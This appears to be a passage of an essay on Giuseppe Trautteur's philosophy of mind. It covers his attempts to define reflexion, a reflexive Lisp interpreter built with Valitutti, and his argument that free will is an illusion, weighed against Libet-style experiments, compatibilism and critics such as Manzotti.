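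The argument works against anyone who thinks that symbols referring to symbols are sufficient for consciousness. A higher-order theorist could answer that an operating system has no thoughts, so its reports on itself are not thoughts about thoughts. Someone willing to call the operating system slightly conscious would see no problem. Trautteur assumed, as most people would, that this view was absurd, but he gave no argument against it.

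His earlier work had been more hopeful about loops. In a 1999 review, Cordeschi and colleagues, including Trautteur, thought loops might be an essential ingredient of subjectivity. They found Jeffrey Gray's model of consciousness practically indistinguishable from cybernetic ones. Gray proposed that we are conscious of the output of a comparator, a brain system that checks what we perceive against what we expected. But a thermostat also compares a reading with a target, and an operating system refers to itself. If loops are essential to subjectivity, something has to distinguish the loops in a brain from these.

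### Three attempts to define reflexion

Trautteur thought that something was reflexion, the folding of a process on itself. He tried three times to define it, and said each attempt came close to violating the principle of identity, which holds that a thing is itself and not something else.

He first described reflexion as the presence of the self to itself. We ordinarily speak of one thing as present to another, as a guest is to a host. If both things are the self, it's unclear what "present" adds to the fact that the self exists.

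His second definition was that the owner of an experience is identical to what is owned. If two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. But I own my headache and it doesn't own me, so it seems that we can't be the same thing.

In the third, conscious experience is a process that experiences itself and, by doing so, constitutes the subject. The process must then include its experience of itself, the experience of that experience, and so on. The account is also circular, since experiencing seems to require a subject, and the subject is supposed to result from the experiencing.

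Trautteur said only that the definitions came close to a violation. They are not strictly contradictory, because logic allows a thing to be related to itself, as when people wash themselves or vote for themselves. The second definition is the most problematic, because owning seems to be a one-way relation.

Damasio was the only author Trautteur knew of who had tackled the phenomenon directly. Damasio proposed that the brain represents its own changing state while it represents something else. Trautteur found this account rather metaphorical, as Damasio himself had acknowledged. It also divides the contents of consciousness into two sorts, the thing represented and the brain's own changes, so it doesn't yet explain how owner and owned could be one.

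### One process in two roles

Trautteur assumed that the nervous system processes symbols. In computation, he wrote, matter does not determine so strictly what counts as a single thing. A piece of wood can't be two chairs at once, but a processor running an interpreter is both a physical machine and a virtual one. So perhaps reflexion occurs when the same thing is "playing different roles at the same time and in two contiguous levels of virtuality".

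This can't be sufficient as it stands, because every computer that runs an interpreter would qualify. A single electrical event in the processor is both a step of the physical machine and part of a step of the virtual one, but this involves no self-reference. The upper level would also have to be about the lower. Trautteur mentioned the "possible relevance" of fixed-point theorems, presumably for this reason, and called the whole idea vague and a work in progress. His titles "L'algoritmo e la mente" (2002) and "Strutture algoritmiche per la coscienza" (2006) suggest he was pursuing an algorithmic approach to the mind throughout these years.

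The main fixed-point theorem of computability theory is the recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. The easiest way into it is a program that prints its own code. A program can't simply contain a complete copy of itself in quotation marks, because the copy would have to contain another copy, without end. The following instruction avoids the problem:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

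Anyone who obeys it writes down exactly the text above. This works because the same words appear both outside the quotation marks, as a command to obey, and inside them, as material to copy.

The theorem generalises this. Let *f* be any computable procedure that turns one program's code into another's. Then some program *e* behaves exactly as its transformed version does. If U is the universal machine, then for every input *x*

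U(*e*, *x*) = U(*f*(*e*), *x*).

To find *e*, let *d*(*n*) be the code of a program that first runs program *n* on *n*, then runs the resulting program on the input *x*. Writing down *d*(*n*) is mechanical, so some program computes *f*(*d*(*n*)) from *n*. Call its code *m*, and let *e* be *d*(*m*). When *e* runs, it first runs *m* on *m*, which produces *f*(*d*(*m*)), which is *f*(*e*). It then runs *f*(*e*) on *x*, so *e* does what *f*(*e*) does. If *f* turns each program into one that prints that program's code, *e* prints its own code.

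To apply this to reflexion (the application is not Trautteur's), let *f* turn each program into an observer that runs the program to the end and then reports on it. The theorem provides a program that behaves as its own observer, which sounds like the folding he wanted, but the program built in the proof never reports anything. It has to finish running itself first, and to do that it has to run itself again. This is the regress from his third definition. A program can print its whole text because the text is complete before the run begins. It can also retrace its earlier steps, but it always stays behind the step it is currently executing.

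It's hard to see why Trautteur's own verdict on self-reference wouldn't apply to this proposal. Fixed points belong to the same body of theory as the undecidability and incompleteness results that he had compared to introspection, and a program that prints itself is no more likely to be a subject than an operating system. He could reply that reflexion concerns the running process and not its code. That is a real difference, but the theorem only establishes that two programs compute the same thing, which doesn't make a process aware of itself while it runs.

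Trautteur thought that reflexion was probably necessary for consciousness, but admitted that this was a demand of introspection and not an established fact. He also conceded that even if engineers built it, the question of why there are feelings, and an owner of them, would remain open. Reflexion would put only "a little dent" in what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem, which is to explain why physical processing comes with experience at all. According to the abstract of a later paper, *Consciousness, illusory freedom, double feel* (Trautteur 2016), he still took first-person experience as given and did not analyse it further.

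### The reflexive interpreter

In 2017 Valitutti and Trautteur built something like reflexion into an interpreter. They started from Damasio's description, which Trautteur had translated into computational terms in his unpublished notes as an agent "processing its own processing while processing an input". To avoid the paradox of identity, they replaced identity with simultaneity, so that two distinct processes run in step.

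An interpreter works in a loop: it takes an instruction, carries it out and goes on to the next. Valitutti and Trautteur enrich this loop in five stages:

1. The interpreter carries out the instruction as usual.
2. It also returns the instruction's code, as a debugger does when it traces a program.
3. It executes that code a second time, so that a mirror copy runs beside the original.
4. It adds an instruction of its own to the copy, which can now do things that the original does not.
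5. The added instruction retrieves the code of the whole program, or part of it, at every step.

They call the result computational reflexion. It belongs to the interpreter, so any program can have it without changes to its own code.

For the proof of concept, they modified a short Lisp interpreter written in Lisp. One example is a function that finds the last element of a list. Given the list (a b c), it returns C, and the modified interpreter also prints four steps with their code and executes each again, with the result C every time. The function works by calling itself on shorter lists, first (b c) and then (c). These calls don't appear in the printout because they occur inside a conditional expression, which the published code passes back to the ordinary interpreter. A programmer could easily fix this, but the mechanism as published doesn't operate at every step.

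Valitutti and Trautteur claim that the mechanism is feasible and takes few instructions, but they do not claim that their interpreter is conscious. They leave open how far the second process should influence the first, and whether a complex program could run this way at a reasonable speed. As one application, they imagine a robot connected to a web service that supplies it with a temporary "streaming of self-awareness".

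The switch to simultaneity solves the logical problem by giving up what made it interesting in 2004, the question of how the owner of an experience could be the same as what is owned. Valitutti and Trautteur say that "self" now refers to a pair of interacting processes, so the owner and the owned are different. The second process observes the first, but nothing observes the second, and adding a third would leave the third unobserved. By the standard of the 2004 remarks, this looks like very frequent introspection. The design also draws on higher-order theories, in particular the idea that a mental state is conscious when a simultaneous state is about it.

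### Would a simulated mind be a mind?

The American philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and asked why anyone should expect a simulated mind to think or feel. Trautteur's distinction between simulation and virtuality partly answers this question. A simulated storm is like a storm only in certain respects, but a virtual calculator really adds. If the brain is a computing machine, a computer running the brain's code would likewise really do what the brain does.

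Trautteur acknowledged that supporters of non-symbolic theories reject the assumption that the brain is such a machine. If experience depends on the chemistry of neurons as wetness depends on water, a program could reproduce everything the brain computes and still leave out the experience. The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene takes the opposite view. The Italian cultural magazine Doppiozero quotes him as saying that consciousness lies in the architecture of the brain and that we will one day be able to simulate its workings in machines. In Trautteur's vocabulary, Dehaene is predicting virtuality, and he is right only if consciousness depends on architecture alone.

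Searle's second objection is more awkward for Trautteur. Searle argued that physics contains no symbols, and that a device runs a program only because somebody interprets its states that way. Trautteur had said much the same about meaning. If programs also depend on an interpreter, they can't explain how interpreters came to exist.

His best reply is in the remark on virtuality, where he insists that codes are effective and material. Loading a different code into a processor changes what the machine does, whether or not anybody interprets the result, so a code has real effects even if its meaning depends on us. But the setting on a thermostat also has real effects, and nobody concludes from this that the thermostat is conscious.

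## Why did he call free will an illusion?

Trautteur assumed that consciousness has a deterministic physical basis. If so, each state of the brain fixes the next, and someone who chose tea this morning could not have chosen coffee unless something earlier had been different. Most people feel that they could have chosen either. In the abstract of *Consciousness, illusory freedom, double feel*, Trautteur calls free will an important part of the common idea of consciousness, but he excludes it from phenomenal consciousness because he holds that it does not exist. He writes that the "incorrigible illusion" of choosing freely still has to be explained, along with its ethical, legal and psychological consequences.

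Trautteur had prepared this step in 2004, when he described free will as "closely, but not necessarily" connected with consciousness. People can feel pain or watch a sunset without choosing anything, so experience doesn't require free choice. He accepts that the feeling of choosing is a real experience and denies only that we have the power we seem to feel.

He presumably used "incorrigible" to mean that knowing about the illusion doesn't cure it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you measure them.

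### Responsibility and chance

Trautteur makes the longer case in a short book, *Il prigioniero libero* ("The free prisoner", 2020). According to the publisher's description, legal codes under every regime assume responsibility and free choice, but the great majority of scientists can find no role for responsibility. A judge asks whether the defendant could have acted otherwise, while a physiologist explains the same act by muscles, nerves and earlier states of the brain, without having to mention a responsible agent.

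Quantum mechanics doesn't rescue free will, even though on the usual interpretation some events have no sufficient cause. If such an event in one of my neurons settled whether I lied or told the truth, I really could have done either, but I would have had no control over which. The philosopher Manzotti (2021) makes this point in *Lo scandalo della libertà*, a review of the book, where he says that a die is no freer than a marble.

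Nencini's (2020) review, *G. Trautteur, Il prigioniero libero*, reports that Trautteur thought we probably describe natural systems as indeterminate because they are extremely complex, not because their parts behave at random. The weather, for example, is hard to predict even if every molecule of air obeys strict laws. He also thought that if we kept the idea of freedom, we would have to treat it as a kind of chance, which is not what defenders of free will want.

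Fotia's doctoral thesis on free will, *Il libero arbitrio. Un'illusione umana?*, explains this old dilemma through two requirements. A free agent must have at least two courses of action available and must have full control over the choice. Determinism rules out the first, and chance rules out the second. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) recounts that the philosophers Galen Strawson and Derk Pereboom also argue that free will is compatible with neither determinism nor indeterminism.

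Compatibilists, who hold that free will and determinism can both be true, reject the first requirement. Trautteur's 2016 article cites the best-known argument for this, which the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Frankfurt imagined a man who decides by himself to do something, while a hidden controller stands ready to force the same decision on him if he wavers. The man never wavers, so the controller never acts. He could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible. If Frankfurt is right, Trautteur's argument refutes the ordinary notion of free will but not responsibility. Incompatibilists answer that the example works only if the man's own decision was free.

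### Libet's experiment

The American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet tried to time the conscious decision to move. His participants watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. They flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before a voluntary movement. Researchers had known about it since the 1960s. *Come funziona il libero arbitrio?* (L'Indipendente, 2023) explains that Libet found it also came before the reported intention.

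The signal is too faint to see clearly in a single recording, so Libet averaged about forty, lined up on the moment when the muscle became active. When participants had not planned the movement, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before that moment, but they reported wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. According to Nencini, Trautteur discusses this 350-millisecond difference in the book. The brain seems to start the movement about a third of a second before the person wants to make it.

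Libet did not reject the idea of free will. He thought people could use the last 200 milliseconds to cancel the movement. But a decision to cancel presumably has causes in the brain too. Trautteur's 2016 article cites a brain-imaging experiment by Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard, who found that part of the frontal lobe was more active when people prepared to press a key and then stopped themselves. This shows that cancelling involves the brain, but it does not show that cancelling begins unconsciously.

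The most serious criticism concerns the readiness potential itself. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that it is largely a product of averaging. In their model, activity *x* in the motor system changes over each short interval Δ*t* by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + noise,

where *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. Activity hovers around *I*/*k*, just below the threshold for movement, until the noise happens to carry it over. A researcher who averages only the stretches of activity that end in a movement has left out those in which the noise died down. The average therefore rises gradually towards the threshold, even though nothing decided to move when the rise began. If the decision is the crossing of the threshold, it comes much later than Libet thought, and most of the gap disappears.

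The reported times are doubtful as well. William Banks and Eve Isham played a beep just after participants pressed a button. The later the beep came, the later people said they had decided to press. The beep can't have changed a decision they had already made, so people must partly work out afterwards when they decided.

Another problem is that the timing of a finger movement has no consequences. Nichelli and Grafman (2023), in *The place of Free Will*, blame much of the dispute on the use of arbitrary decisions to measure free will. In 2019, Uri Maoz, Liad Mudrik and colleagues had compared arbitrary decisions with consequential ones by asking people to choose between charities. The readiness potential appeared as usual before choices that made no difference to what either charity received, but it was absent or much weaker before choices that could determine which charity got $1,000.

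Even if Libet was right about the timing, an act that begins unconsciously might still be a person's own. *How Could Conscious Experiences Affect Brains?* treats conscious control as partly a voluntary process of the preconscious mind, and concludes that biological determinism is compatible with the free will we experience.

Bonicalzi (2015), in *Libet-like Experiments and the Efficacy of the Will*, observes that scepticism about free will increasingly relies on such experiments, and gives theoretical reasons for doubting them. Trautteur's conclusion doesn't depend on them, because even if people became aware of wanting to move at the very instant the brain began to prepare, the wanting would still have earlier causes or be partly random. And if noise determines when the finger moves, as in Schurger's model, the timing is also due to chance.

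### Wegner and the feeling of willing

Libet's result concerns when we become aware of wanting to act. The American psychologist Daniel Wegner tried to explain why we feel that the wanting causes the act. In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002) he argued that the brain produces this feeling by inference. We feel that we willed an action if a thought about it came just before it, the thought fits the action, and no other cause is obvious. But the thought and the action may both come from unconscious processes, in which case the thought doesn't cause the action. According to Nencini, Trautteur opens his book with a very personal choice and uses it to reintroduce this theory.

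In one experiment, Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had a participant and an accomplice move a cursor together over pictures of small objects. The participant heard a word through headphones, such as "swan", and the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on the swan. Participants were more inclined to say they had meant to stop there if they heard the word a few seconds before the stop than if they heard it half a minute before or just afterwards.

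People can feel that they intended something that somebody else did, but that doesn't show that our intentions never cause our actions. Nencini reports that Trautteur considered freedom one of the brain's many illusions, along with our sense of time, which doesn't follow the timing of events in the brain. Those other illusions make this one less surprising, but the claim that the feeling of freedom is always mistaken has to rest on the argument about determinism and chance.

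### Two readings of the book

Nencini and Manzotti read *Il prigioniero libero* in nearly opposite ways. Nencini thinks it follows Libet and Wegner in concluding that freedom is an illusion produced by the brain, a hypothesis that Trautteur traced to Lucretius, Spinoza and the Victorian biologist Thomas Henry Huxley. Manzotti thinks Trautteur's logic refutes the attempt to reduce freedom to an illusion, and that if science can't explain freedom, the problem is with science.

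In his 2016 abstract, Trautteur states that free will does not exist. This supports Nencini's reading, and neither reviewer mentions a change of mind. Nencini also gives page numbers for the main steps of the argument. Manzotti presents his strongest objections to calling free will an illusion as his own rather than Trautteur's, and concedes that Trautteur was too rigorous to defend romantic ideas of freedom.

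Still, Manzotti may be right about how the book treats particular arguments. The publisher describes it as an attempt to clear away false solutions, and Nencini compares its method to guerrilla warfare: Trautteur presents a study that reassures believers in freedom, then immediately one that unsettles them. A reader could easily remember the attacks on one side better than those on the other. Someone can also believe a conclusion while thinking most arguments for it are bad.

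A later article in Doppiozero, the magazine that published Manzotti's review, groups the book with one by the philosopher Christian List, who defends free will, and says both recognise freedom as vital. Trautteur could hold that view without believing in free will, because a belief can be both vital and false. He quotes an unknown author's line, "I believe in free will, I have no choice", near the end of the book.

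### Who is deceived, and why?

Manzotti has two objections to calling freedom an illusion, and both apply to Trautteur whichever reading is right. The first is that an illusion requires someone who is deceived. If there is only a brain, who wrongly believes they are free?

An illusion needs somebody to have it, which is a problem for people who deny that there is any subject of experience. Trautteur took first-person experience as given and denied only free choice, so he could say who has the illusion. Similarly, a cinema audience is real even though the continuous movement it seems to see is a series of still pictures. He had no theory of what a subject is, but he didn't need one to say that subjects can be wrong about the causes of their actions. A choice that seems to have no prior cause may still have one, even though a pain that seems to hurt does hurt.

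Manzotti considers his other objection stronger. He asks why the nervous system would give the subject an illusion of free will if the brain makes all the decisions and the subject is powerless.

Part of the answer is that a choice can have effects without being free. A chess program follows fixed rules, and its calculations still determine which piece moves. If my deliberation is a process in my brain, it can likewise control what I do even though it has causes of its own. *Quantum propensities in the brain cortex and free will* (2021) objects that a deterministic illusion of freedom could last only if our desires always matched what physics compels us to do, which it considers implausible. But if the same physical process produces the desire and then the action, we should expect them to match well.

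An illusion can arise without a deceiver. To learn from its mistakes, a brain has to distinguish the movements it produces from those that happen to it. It could do this simply by marking some actions as "mine", without recording all their causes. We might then feel like the first cause of an action because we can't perceive the earlier ones. Some people think the illusion itself is useful. According to Doppiozero, the neuropsychologist Louis Cozzolino thinks it helps us survive by giving us confidence. Others have suggested that believing in free will makes people behave better. In support of this, participants in one experiment cheated more after reading that free will is an illusion, but later attempts to repeat that result have mostly failed.

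All of these explanations require the illusion to change behaviour, and the remaining part of Manzotti's objection is about experience. Huxley, whose treatment of consciousness Trautteur called admirable, compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no influence on the engine. If experience likewise has no influence on the brain, evolution can explain why the brain marks actions as its own, but not why the marking feels like anything, because the feeling makes no difference to survival. If experience is instead the same thing as a brain process, it has the effects of that process. It isn't clear from the abstract which of these views Trautteur held. Huxley's view has the further difficulty that the feeling of freedom would not have caused what Trautteur wrote about it.

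### Ethics and law

According to the publisher's description of Trautteur's book, applying the scientific attitude to responsibility in everyday life would immediately paralyse everyday life. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that free will is an incorrigible illusion. If the sense of choosing survives every argument, people will go on deliberating whatever they believe about physics. Courts are more vulnerable to disruption because they have to justify their punishments. Trautteur thought these legal effects still needed explaining, and neither the abstract nor the description contains a proposal for reform.

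Manzotti argues that law collapses without freedom because it rests on *mens rea*, the guilty mind, which he defines as a person free to act or not to act. In criminal law the term usually refers to something narrower, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. A court can establish that someone meant to kill without deciding whether the intention had earlier causes. It can also lock up a dangerous person to protect others, or fine one driver to deter the rest. But without free will, retribution, making people suffer only because they deserve it, becomes hard to defend. Fotia welcomes this and expects that the end of moral responsibility would make people more altruistic and empathetic. That is a prediction about psychology, and the failed cheating experiments are a reason for caution about such predictions in either direction.

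The book also illustrates this loss with the case of a soldier who is ordered to shoot innocent people in 1941. He refuses, is made to join the condemned, and dies with them moments later. Manzotti sees this as a choice of values beyond the reach of science. A determinist can accept that the soldier acted on his values, and can admire him for them, but has to add that, with those values and in that situation, he could not have fired.
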